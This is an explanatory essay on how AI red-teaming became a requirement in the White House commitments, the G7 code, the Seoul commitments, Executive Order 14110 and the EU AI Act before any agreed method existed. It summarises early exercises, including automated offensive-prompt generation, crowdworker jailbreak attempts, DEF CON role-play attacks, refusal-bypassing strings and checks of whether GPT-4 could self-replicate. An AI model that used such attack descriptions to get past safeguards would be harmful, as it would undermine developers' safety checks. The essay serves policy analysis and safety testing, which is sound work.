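# Laws and Commitments That Required AI Red-Teaming Before There Was an Agreed Method

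## Red-teaming before governments required it

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking or provoking a system, as an adversary might, to find its flaws. Soldiers and computer-security staff did it for decades before anyone applied it to AI, where it usually means trying to make a model produce something its developer does not want, such as a racial slur or instructions for a crime. Governments began to rely on the practice in 2023. The White House obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 that October, and the European Union later wrote "adversarial testing" into its AI Act. No agreed method existed at the time. Developers had published a handful of exercises, which differed in who attacked, what the attackers were after and how success was judged.

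### From war games to computer security

The "red" in red-teaming comes from Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the idea from there to the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The US military was formally using the phrase as early as the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon set up red-team units with the broader job of challenging its planners' assumptions.

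Computer security adopted the practice in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators simulate attackers against classified systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for the US government, defines a *red team* in its glossary as a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary's attack on an enterprise's defences. The team works from a threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, by what means, with what resources and to what end. A team playing a criminal gang that wants customer records will behave differently from one playing a foreign intelligence service, and each knows what would count as success.

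A penetration test is narrower than a red team exercise. NIST's catalogue of security controls, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces in *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, describes a penetration test as a search for exploitable vulnerabilities in a system or a single component, within set limits of time, resources and skill. In a red team exercise, according to the catalogue text at ATO Pathways, the team tries to compromise the organisation's mission and business functions, and it may trick staff by email or telephone as well as attack software. A penetration test might find a hole in a bank's login server, while a red team exercise would also show whether anyone at the bank notices the intruder.

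An audit, unlike a red-teaming exercise, must start from a standard. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers could back up their claims about safety, defines auditing as a structured check of an organisation's present or past behaviour against principles, regulations or norms. A red team needs only a goal, and it reports any vulnerabilities it finds. If it finds none, the system may be sound or the team may have been weak. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier security researchers who warned against treating red-teaming as an audit, because people then share less about possible vulnerabilities. A regulator who wants to know whether a model is safe enough needs to check it against a standard, as an auditor does.

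### How the term came to cover chatbots

AI researchers at first used "red teaming" in much the same sense as security professionals. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested red team exercises for AI and listed open questions about them, including who should be responsible and whether the surface open to attack was too broad for testers to find most serious vulnerabilities. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* described an exercise as a "structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in an organisation, its plans or its technology, often by people who adopt an attacker's mindset, and said that best practices were still at an early stage. In December 2021, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* still used "red teams" for professionals who take an adversary's view of a system to find exploitable weaknesses.

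The meaning of "red teaming" widened in 2022 with work on language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) used the term for probing a model for harmful outputs, by hand or automatically, and then updating the model to avoid them. This moved the target from an organisation and its defences to the text a model produces. It also made an adversary optional, because an offensive reply to an innocent question counted as a find. Majumdar and colleagues recall that when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few people in AI without a military or cybersecurity background knew the term. Within months it was widely used.

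Some security specialists disliked the new usage. After a public hacking contest in August 2023, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, discussed their complaint in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* In their view, typing clever prompts is closer to stress-testing software than to emulating an attack, and it misses threats such as theft of the model or poisoning of its training data. OpenAI kept the term, but acknowledged in a footnote to its *GPT-4 System Card* that it caused confusion and said it was working towards clearer language to avoid "false assurances".

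The complaint is fair about security, but a generative model can also do harm with no attacker present, which the older sense of "red-teaming" barely covers. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* gives an example from the 2022 DEF CON hacker conference, where a visitor typed "good nurses" into an image generator and got pictures unfit for the workplace.

### The methods in use by autumn 2023

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, automated the attacker's role. They gave the language model Gopher the heading of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list. They then put the questions to a chatbot built on the same model and ran the replies through a classifier, a smaller model they had trained to recognise offensive language. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies,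 or 3.7 per cent.

They then trained the question-writer further, rewarding it whenever the chatbot's reply was offensive. The rate of offensive replies rose above 40 per cent, although the chatbot itself had not changed. However, 78 per cent of the questions now contained the word "invisible", and asked something like what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. A failure rate depends on the attack as much as on the model, and a tester who aims for a high rate can end up finding the same flaw thousands of times.

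The DeepMind team also looked for leaked training data, and found 1,709 replies that repeated at least 13 consecutive words from it. A text search can detect such repetition, but judging offensiveness depended entirely on the classifier, and Perez and colleagues warned that a flawed one would miss failures. They published their method and many examples but, as Feffer and colleagues note, not the full set of attacks.

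At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Ganguli and colleagues paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States, most of them recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to try to talk an AI assistant into saying "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". After each turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two possible replies, and at the end rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The researchers chose not to define "harmful" because they considered it too subjective. They released all 38,961 attacks, the only full dataset released from the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues later compared.

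They were also unusually frank that the scoring was unreliable, since people who read the same transcript often disagreed about whether the attack had worked. Three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the conversations, and the researchers measured agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker with Fleiss's kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was 0.32, or 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to yes or no.

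The main finding also depended on which score was used. Ganguli and colleagues had trained a second model on the workers' choices to give every reply a harmlessness score. By that score, assistants trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The harmlessness score is weaker evidence than the ratings because the researchers had trained those same assistants to maximise it.

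Coverage was also uneven. About 50 workers produced roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, and because they were paid per task, a few of them wrote many variations on a template. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the training data had included code. Some workers did ask how to build a bomb or make methamphetamine, but the researchers could not be sure that those workers knew enough chemistry to judge the answers.

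OpenAI dealt with that last problem by inviting specialists to test GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. From August 2022, it recruited more than 50 experts in fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and healthcare, and gave them early versions of the model, including one with minimal safeguards. In each round of testing, OpenAI guessed where the risk was highest, had people probe there, and added safeguards before trying again. The Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and concluded that it probably could not yet.

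This expert work was qualitative and gave OpenAI a list of risks to work on. The company used separate automated tests to measure how often the model produced forbidden output. OpenAI published its account in a system card, the report that a developer issues with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. It said that the examples were cherry-picked, that the experts mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that the exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation of the risks. The card describes the kinds of things the experts could get GPT-4 to do, but not how much effort it took.

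The fourth method was to invite the public to test models. AI Village, which runs AI events at DEF CON, and the non-profits SeedAI and Humane Intelligence held a contest in Las Vegas in August 2023 with White House support, and 2,244 people took part. Each had 50 minutes with a model chosen at random from those of Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability, as TechRepublic reported in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*. The organisers concealed which company's model was which.

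Participants picked from 21 challenges, and the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give the wording of each. Some had a checkable answer, such as extracting a hidden credit card number. Others needed judgement, such as getting the model to treat a majority and a minority group inconsistently. Participants held 2,350 conversations on the credit card challenge and only 191 on the one about inconsistent treatment.

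Participants submitted an attack for grading when they thought it had worked. Graders accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, which is 42 per cent, though the figure on the slides is 45.39 per cent. They accepted submissions most often for faulty arithmetic (76 per cent) and false geography (61 per cent), according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*. These rates leave out attempts that participants thought had failed, so they cannot show how often a model fails in ordinary use.

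The organisers had worried about grading beforehand. At a trial run at Howard University in July, AI Village's organiser lacked the cultural background to grade several submissions, and concluded that final grades needed more than one person. The companies could not be compared either, because some had supplied research models with little safety training and others had supplied complete services with extra layers of filtering. The organisers had agreed with the companies to delay disclosure for six months, and they released the dataset and a report in 2024. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) summarises the report. The most successful attacks, such as asking for a story or a role play, were hard to distinguish from ordinary use.

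These exercises were the main public precedents when officials were drafting the first requirements. The models are long obsolete, and developers have since built far more elaborate procedures. DEF CON also changed its approach a year later. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes a successor contest about properly reporting flaws in a single model.

### What an agreed method would have to fix

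Ganguli and colleagues ended their paper with open questions, including who should red-team, what instructions testers should get and what counts as a successful attempt. Feffer and colleagues, whose six cases include all four exercises above, found no consensus on scope, structure or assessment, and wrote a longer list of questions for anyone planning a test. CSET had warned regulators in 2023 that without a common definition a testing requirement would be "wide open for interpretation". Together, these sources suggest seven things a method must specify before two teams could run the same test and get comparable results.

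1. Target: which version of the model the team attacks, at what stage of development, and with which safeguards switched on.
2. Threat model: whose behaviour the team is imitating and what harm it is looking for. "Make it behave badly" leaves this to each tester.
3. Testers: who attacks, with what expertise, and whether they work for the developer. Crowdworkers and chemists find different things.
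4. Effort: how much time, computing power and access the testers get. Feffer and colleagues ask whether these resources realistically match those of the adversary.
5. Scoring: who or what decides that an attack succeeded, and by what definition.
6. Pass mark: how many successes, or how serious a success, would mean that the model has failed. The four exercises set no such level. Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society told Axios, for *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out*, that policymakers and companies had yet to determine what models should be allowed to share. Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) adds that even a clean result covers only the tests that the team actually ran, and so cannot serve as a seal of approval.
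7. Report: what the developer discloses, to whom and when. Developers or organisers published specific examples of harmful output in only half of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined.

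## What the legal texts require and what they leave open

From July 2023, officials wrote red-teaming into agreements, orders and laws that bind companies in different ways. Companies promised to test under the White House commitments, the G7 code of conduct and the Seoul commitments. Executive Order 14110 required them to report test results to the US government, but a company that ran no tests had none to report. The EU AI Act requires companies to test. Colorado and Texas offered a legal defence to companies that uncovered a violation through their own testing.

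### Promises to test

Seven US companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to the first set of promises in July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the eight promises, beginning with "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". Each company would develop a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" for each major release and draw on independent experts. The companies were to give "significant attention" to five subjects: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; the use of tools, including control of physical equipment; self-replication; and societal harms such as discrimination.

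The adjectives set no minimum, though they sound demanding. A "detailed" regime could use two testers or two hundred, and last a week or six months. The drafters acknowledged that model evaluations, including red-teaming, were "an open area of scientific inquiry". The companies promised both to carry out red-teaming and to advance research on how to do it.

The promises covered only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so no model on the market in July 2023 was covered. A second version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), followed in September and instead compared a new model with the company's own best one. Under that wording, a small developer would have to red-team a model far weaker than GPT-4 if it was more powerful than the developer's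 previous best. Neither version explains how to decide whether one model is "overall" more powerful than another.

Companies also promised to publish the results of "adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". The commitments did not define fitness or adversarial testing, or explain whether adversarial testing differed from red-teaming. Companies could hold back findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. An Associated Press report published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), pointed out that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Most of the companies were already red-teaming internally, according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. For the first time, all of them agreed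 to let outside experts test their systems before release.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, issued on 30 October 2023, calls for internal and independent external testing "through a combination of methods for evaluations, such as red-teaming". The words "such as" make red-teaming optional, so a company could follow the code by using other kinds of evaluation. But the G7 added two conditions that the White House had left out. Testing should take place "in secure environments" and at "several checkpoints throughout the AI lifecycle", particularly before deployment.

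The G7 also named more dangers, including nuclear weapons, models that train other models, disinformation, and an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting an entire city. The longer list gives testers more subjects to cover, but no more guidance on how thoroughly to test each one. The G7 governments presented the code as a stopgap for companies to follow while governments worked out "more enduring and/or detailed" rules.

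In May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, signed a third set of promises at a summit in Seoul. Others joined later. The text, which the AI policy database AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists red-teaming for "severe and novel threats" among "current best practices". There was not yet an agreed method for red-teaming, and the companies reserved the right to change their approach because of "the evolving state of the science".

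The Seoul text went further than its predecessors on what should happen after a test. Each company undertook to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The text states that "it should be possible" to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but does not specify who should be able to do so. This is the closest any of the three agreements comes to a pass mark. However, each company chooses its own thresholds and need only consider evaluation results "as appropriate". If a company defines its threshold in terms that its red team never measured, the team can find serious flaws without triggering any consequence.

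### A duty to report: Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on the same day that the G7 issued its code. Section 3(d) defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...", which is almost word for word the description in the 2020 report *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*.

The rest of the definition describes what usually happens. Testing takes place "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI", and dedicated red teams "most often" perform it. The definition therefore allows testing on either an isolated copy of a model or a live public product. Testers can safely push an isolated copy much further, but only the live product shows how the model behaves with its filters, search tools and real users. Because collaboration isn't required either, an independent researcher who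 attacks a model without its developer's help could also be red-teaming.

The definition also includes many kinds of flaws, including "harmful or discriminatory outputs", "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", "limitations" and possible misuse. Lawyers writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy concluded that it went well beyond security and did not strictly require adversarial methods. It arguably covered penetration tests, bug bounties and automated scanning, which use different methods for different purposes. The lawyers warned officials against conflating these and thought NIST's guidance might narrow the term.

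The order's definitions create another difficulty. Section 3 defines an AI model as a component of an information system, and an AI system as any software, hardware or tool that uses AI. It defines red-teaming as a search for flaws in a system, but the reporting duty concerns the performance of a model. A chatbot's filter may catch a dangerous answer that the underlying model readily produces, so testing the system and testing the model can give opposite results.

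Section 4.2 required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to give the government the results of "relevant AI red-team testing based on guidance developed by NIST". These were broadly trained models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping non-experts make weapons, and a model counted even if its safeguards blocked such uses. Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

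That guidance did not exist, and the timetable in the order ensured that reporting would begin without it. The Commerce Department had 90 days to impose the reporting duty, until late January 2024, while NIST had 270 days to write its guidelines, until late July. For the six months in between, the drafters added an interim clause. Until NIST acted, companies had to include the results of any red-team testing they had conducted on four dangers:

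- making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them;
- using software or tools "to influence real or virtual events";
- self-replication or propagation.

The interim clause made the order more specific about harm, but unevenly. A plan for a biological weapon is fairly definite to look for, while influencing "real or virtual events" could include an AI agent booking a flight. The interim list also omits chemical and nuclear weapons, which are in the order's definition of a dual-use model, and discrimination, which is in its definition of red-teaming.

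The clause required companies to hand over the results of "any" tests they had conducted, but it did not require them to conduct tests. A company that had never examined its model's knowledge of biology could truthfully report that it had no results, and would have less to disclose than one that had looked carefully. The main clause has a similar weakness, since it covers tests based on NIST's guidance but does not expressly oblige companies to carry them out. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

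### A duty to test: the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, makes testing compulsory for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. This category is for the most capable models, and the Act presumes that it includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Since 2 August 2025, *Article 55* has required these providers to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

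No standardised protocol for such testing existed when legislators adopted the Act. Eight months earlier, the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a survey of the field prepared for its AI summit, acknowledged that many relevant properties of models had no accepted evaluation method and that the reliability of existing methods was unclear. After the Act's adoption, researchers at ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, were still proposing guidelines and independent red-teaming as a way to obtain standardised results.

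Until a harmonised standard is published, Article 55 lets providers rely on codes of practice to show that they comply. A European standards body adopts a harmonised standard at the European Commission's request, and a company that follows it is legally presumed to have met the duties it covers. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Commission published the voluntary Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duty took effect.

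The terms "standardised" and "state of the art" are also in some tension. A protocol becomes standard only after people have used it, debated it and agreed on it, and by then testers may have found stronger attacks. A provider may therefore have to choose between an agreed protocol that is out of date and a newer attack that is not yet part of any standard. The article does not specify which requirement should prevail.

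The Act never defines adversarial testing either. It comes closest in a parenthesis in Annex XI, which lists the technical documents that providers must keep. *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*, by the law firm CMS, quotes the annex as requiring, "where applicable", a detailed description of the measures for "internal and/or external adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)". The parenthesis gives red-teaming as one example of adversarial testing and names no others.

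The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds a little detail on when to test and who should do it. A recital explains the purpose of an EU law and helps courts interpret it, but creates no duty of its own. This one calls for evaluation "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", with adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". The "or" allows a provider to rely entirely on its own staff. In the White House commitments, companies had promised both internal and external red-teaming, so their voluntary promise was stricter than the law on this point.

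The Act defines the systemic risk that testers should look for by its consequences. The risk must come from the model's most advanced capabilities, be able to spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Testers can learn from this definition which results would be serious, but not whether to imitate a teenager, a criminal gang or a foreign state.

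### A defence for companies that tested

Colorado's 2024 AI law dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. If the state's attorney general accused a company of a violation, the company could defend itself by showing that it had discovered and cured the problem through adversarial testing or red-teaming, and that it followed NIST's framework for managing AI risks or an equivalent. Texas's 2025 law similarly protected a company that discovered its own violation through testing, including red-team testing.

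Colorado's legislators referred to NIST for the meaning of the two terms. This let them use the terms without defining them themselves, and a new NIST definition could change the defence without a vote by the legislature. However, NIST's glossary definition of a red team fits the law awkwardly because it concerns an organisation's security, and testers can discover that a hiring tool ranks women below men without attacking it.

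A defence also creates a different incentive from a duty. These provisions protect a company only if its test uncovers the violation. That gives it a better reason to test thoroughly than anything in the executive order, under which a company that found less had less to report. But the incentive matters only to a company that expects to be sued, and neither legislature described what a competent test would involve.

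### The texts against the seven items

The table compares the three promises and the two federal or EU duties with the seven things a method must specify. It omits the Colorado and Texas defences, which specify none of the seven. "Open" means the company decides.

| | White House | G7 | Seoul commitments | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Major new models beyond the 2023 frontier; version and safeguards open | Advanced AI systems, at several checkpoints; safeguards open | Frontier models and systems; version and safeguards open | Dual-use models, initially above 10^26 operations; version and safeguards open | Models with systemic risk, especially before first release; version and safeguards open |
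| Threat model | List of dangers; attacker open | Longer list; non-state actors mentioned for weapons | "Severe and novel threats"; attacker open | Four interim dangers; non-state actors for biological weapons | "Systemic risks"; attacker open |
| Testers | Internal and external, with independent experts | Internal and independent external | Internal and external | Open | Internal or external |
| Effort | Open | Open | Open | Open | "State of the art" tools; time and access open |
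| Scoring | Open | Open | Open | Left to NIST | Left to "standardised protocols" |
| Pass mark | Open | Open | Each company sets its own thresholds | Open | Open |
| Report | Results to the public, with exceptions for dangerous capabilities | Results to the public | Public account of the company's approach; more detail to governments | Results to the US government | Technical documents for the AI Office |

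The drafters were most precise about which companies and models they wanted to cover and who should receive the results. These are ordinary regulatory questions that lawyers can settle without running a test. The rows for effort and scoring are almost empty, although the time testers have and how graders define success can determine the result. The target row is also less complete than it looks, because a threshold of 10^26 operations identifies a model but not which version testers should attack. A developer may have several versions, from a raw model that answers anything to a finished product with layers of filters.

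### Two tests that satisfy one clause

A company that had to report on biological weapons under the executive order's interim clause could have chosen between two well-known kinds of exercise. Both appear in *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024), a comment from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

In the simpler exercise, the company hires five biologists for 30 hours each to question the model, with its safeguards on, and write down any answer they consider dangerous. The total of 150 hours is close to what Anthropic's biosecurity experts spent on a version of Claude. At about $100 an hour, the rate OpenAI paid its outside experts for GPT-4, the work costs $15,000. The company reports that the biologists found 12 worrying answers and that it has since blocked them.

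The other exercise follows a RAND Corporation study that assigned 14 teams of three researchers to plan a biological attack based on one of four scenarios. Some teams could use the internet and one of two language models, while others had only the internet. Eight specialists in biology and security then judged the plans. If the company copied this design and each of the 42 participants worked one 40-hour week at the same rate, their time would cost $168,000. The company might report that the teams with the model planned no better than the teams without it.

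Both exercises are structured efforts to find risks from misuse, and both concern how far a model lowers the barrier to biological weapons. Either would have satisfied the interim clause. Yet a report of 12 dangerous answers would probably alarm an official, while a report that the model made no difference would probably reassure one. Both reports could be accurate, because the dangerous answers might repeat what anyone can find with a search engine. The reverse could also happen if the model refused all the biologists' requests but a team with a week to work found a way around the refusals.

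The more expensive test is not necessarily better. RAND divided 14 teams among three conditions, an average of fewer than five per condition, so only a large difference between conditions would have been easy to detect. The biologists could also examine many more topics than a team working through one scenario. Their exercise tests what the model will reveal, while RAND's measures how much it helps. The clause did not specify which the government wanted to know, so a company would have had little reason to spend the extra $153,000.

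Both exercises could pass as adversarial testing under the AI Act. A regulator might object that having five biologists test a model through a chat window does not represent the state of the art, but would have no protocol to compare the exercise with.

### Practice did not fill the gaps

Vague legal terms sometimes work because everyone in a trade knows what they mean. A law can require "reasonable" wiring if electricians already agree on how to wire a house. Feffer and colleagues checked whether AI developers had a similar shared understanding of red-teaming by examining six exercises, 104 research papers and the public comments NIST received on the order.

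The study's cases include the four exercises that predate the mandates, Microsoft's work on Bing Chat, and Anthropic's test of Claude 2 for national security threats. The study relied on public reports and news stories, so companies may have done more, or more consistent, work in private. The public material showed disagreement at nearly every step.

Some organisations ran one round of tests, while others used early results to decide where to look next. Microsoft did both under one name. According to Ee and colleagues, it began with an open-ended exploration by 20 specialists and later ran weekly "sprints" with more than 50 participants. Most of the six exercises had broad aims, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. Organisers hoped this would produce varied attacks, but people with little time often reused attacks that had already worked.

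The testers were handpicked experts, members of the public or other language models. Members of the public had 30 to 50 minutes per task and could use the model only through its ordinary interface. In two of the cases, red-teaming went on for six or seven months before release, and some experts could use versions without safeguards. Automated attacks usually required full access to the model's parameters. As a result, subjects that took longer to attack could go untested in the public exercises, while experts explored the risks they knew about in more depth.

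All six exercises uncovered harmful or risky behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. The developers may have fixed the worst problems, but Feffer and colleagues often could not tell, because developers gave few details of their fixes and had no common way to report whether these had worked. The developers also did not publish the full costs of the exercises, which makes it hard for an outside group to plan a comparable test. Outsiders could not compare the exercises, but each was useful to its developer because it revealed problems that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

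The research literature was no more uniform. Feffer and colleagues sorted the 104 papers by kind of risk and method of attack. Sixty-nine dealt only with "dissentive" risks, such as hate speech, where people may disagree about whether an output is harmful. Another 19 dealt only with "consentive" risks, such as leaks of private data, which the team considered unacceptable in any context. Fourteen covered both kinds and two covered neither. The classification is debatable. It counts bomb-making instructions as dissentive because similar information is easy to find and may be acceptable in context. Still, it suggests that most researchers were studying harms that are hard to score consistently. Crowdworkers and reviewers in Anthropic's 2022 exercise had already often disagreed about such harms.

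People wrote and judged the attacks by hand in 20 of the papers. In 42, they used AI to help, for example to generate questions or grade answers. In 14, a program repeatedly altered a prompt until it got past the model's defences, and in 28, researchers targeted a particular weakness, such as the training process or poor coverage of a language. The assumed attackers also differed widely across the papers. Some could only type questions, while others could poison the training data or run a copy of the model with its safety training removed. A model might withstand attackers who can only type questions and still be defenceless against those who can run such a copy.

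There was no settled procedure for responding to a weakness once someone had found it. Feffer and colleagues found that most developers' public responses to reported weaknesses were muted. In one exception, OpenAI responded to researchers who had made ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data by making the attack harder and forbidding it in its terms of use. It did so only after the researchers published their findings, 90 days after notifying the company.

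Feffer and colleagues concluded that red-teaming practices varied too much for a regulatory requirement to rely on the term alone, and that using it to quiet every safety concern "verges on security theater". They proposed that any report on a red-teaming exercise should state at least the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, what the developer changed as a result, and what other evaluations the developer had done.

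### What companies and researchers asked NIST for

NIST asked the public for advice in December 2023, before writing its guidelines. Feffer and colleagues found that many companies with red teams of their own wanted NIST to define "red-teaming", which suggests that even specialists did not agree on what the order meant by it. Google complained that people used the term as "a catch-all" for all sorts of safety tests, which it called confusing and possibly counterproductive. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wanted common definitions and global standards. Meta suggested that NIST collect examples of good practice.

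The respondents who offered definitions did not agree on one. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said that red-teaming prompts look like ordinary language, unlike the prompts in research on adversarial attacks. This definition would exclude some automated methods that other researchers call red-teaming, such as having a program search for a string of characters that disables a model's refusals. OpenAI and Mozilla, among others, wanted NIST to distinguish tests of a model from tests of the complete system. OpenAI said it retests ChatGPT when the interface changes, even if the model does not.

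The sharpest disagreement was over the role of outside testers. Google advised NIST to require or recommend external red-teaming only "where necessary and technologically feasible", and to give developers time to repair a flaw before anyone reported it. It also argued that many flaws did not need to be made public unless users had to act or an attacker had already caused harm. Intel preferred to start with technical staff and professional red-teamers and bring in other experts as needed. Mozilla and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, wanted independent or more representative testers.

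Only months earlier, Google had signed the White House commitments, which included external red-teaming and public results. The positions are compatible, since a company can volunteer for something it does not want an agency to demand of every developer. But they show that the definition was more than a technical matter, because whoever wrote it would decide how much access outsiders got, how much companies had to disclose and who paid.

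Ee and colleagues identified four kinds of exercise that people were calling red-teaming: risk-finding by a developer's own staff, risk-finding by outside experts, large public contests, and simulations of a determined adversary. They wanted NIST to define each kind, and for the gravest kinds of misuse they recommended simulations with a control group that does not have the model. Companies would then have known which test suited which danger. A requirement for "adversary simulation with a control group", for example, would have excluded the cheaper of the two tests described above.

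### The case for leaving the details until later

The people who negotiated these texts knew that the method was unfinished, and had reasons for going ahead. The White House was concerned about speed. In an interview quoted by KTVZ, Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who managed AI policy, said that the technology was "moving farther and faster than anything we've seen before". Companies would have kept releasing more powerful models while officials waited for an agreed method. Reed called the commitments "a bridge to where we need to go" that would help industry and government develop the capacity to make AI safe. On this view, companies would learn how to test through practice, and officials would learn what to ask for by reading the results.

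A second reason was that detailed rules might soon be out of date. Ee and colleagues wanted a clearer definition, but for this reason they advised NIST to specify the outcomes evaluators should look for, not the technical methods for finding them. Supporters of the Seoul commitments made a similar point in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Anna Makanju of OpenAI welcomed the commitments' emphasis on refining approaches as the science developed, and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto praised their flexibility. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected them to speed up the creation of shared standards.

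It was also sensible to leave the method to specialists, because a president's staff or a parliament is poorly placed to decide how many hours a biologist should spend testing a model. The executive order gave that task to NIST, with a deadline, and told the Energy Department to build tools for evaluating nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. The order's stated aim was "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". The EU left the method to standards bodies and, in the meantime, to a code of practice. Both arrangements allow specialists to revise the method without reopening the law.

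These arguments are persuasive about attack methods, since a law that prescribed the jailbreaks of 2023 would have been useless within a year or two. They are weaker reasons for leaving the other items open, because much of what was missing did not depend on scientific progress. Even without an agreed method, a developer can disclose how many people tested a model, for how long, with what expertise, and whether its safeguards were on.

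In the week before the order and the G7 code, the UK government published a menu of practices that included reporting the time and resources spent on an evaluation, the evaluators' expertise and independence, the access they had, and the likely limitations of their work. It suggested that outside evaluators should have enough time, versions of the model without safety measures, and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). It also proposed that companies define risk thresholds precisely enough for different observers with the same information to agree on whether a model had crossed them. But the government expressly declined to mandate any combination of these practices.

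Delegating the details to specialists allows flexibility, but until they finish, each company fills in the missing items for itself, and a regulator who considers a test inadequate has no agreed standard to cite. The arrangement in the order was especially fragile because the reporting duty, the definition and NIST's instructions all depended on a document that the next president could cancel with a signature. The AI Act is harder to undo, but its duty to test took effect before a harmonised standard was ready.

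## How US agencies and states tried to supply a method

Executive Order 14110 gave NIST 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to write red-teaming guidelines. That day, NIST published a guide to the risks of generative AI, a first draft of advice on preventing misuse of powerful models, and free testing software. None of these explained how to run a red-teaming exercise from start to finish. President Trump revoked the order six months later. Since then, federal agencies have built a voluntary, classified test of AI models' hacking ability, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that hold large developers to safety plans they write themselves.

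### Advice before the deadline

In February 2024, Elham Tabassi, the new chief technology officer of the US AI Safety Institute at NIST, described NIST's assignment at a workshop in Pittsburgh. NIST was counting on help from a consortium of more than 200 organisations, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024).

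Hoda Heidari, one of Feffer's co-authors, gave the workshop a list of points for the guidelines to cover. It includes almost everything a method must specify, as well as what instructions and AI tools the testers get and who can verify their report.

However, Heidari's list does not include a pass mark. A team can decide in advance how to judge whether its exercise succeeded without deciding how bad the findings must be before the developer withholds the model.

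The workshop concluded that red-teaming needed a functional definition and that teams should test whole systems, not only the models inside them. NIST's deadline was five months away, and speakers on one panel were still asking whether red-teaming had to be adversarial or could be any search for flaws.

### What NIST published in July 2024

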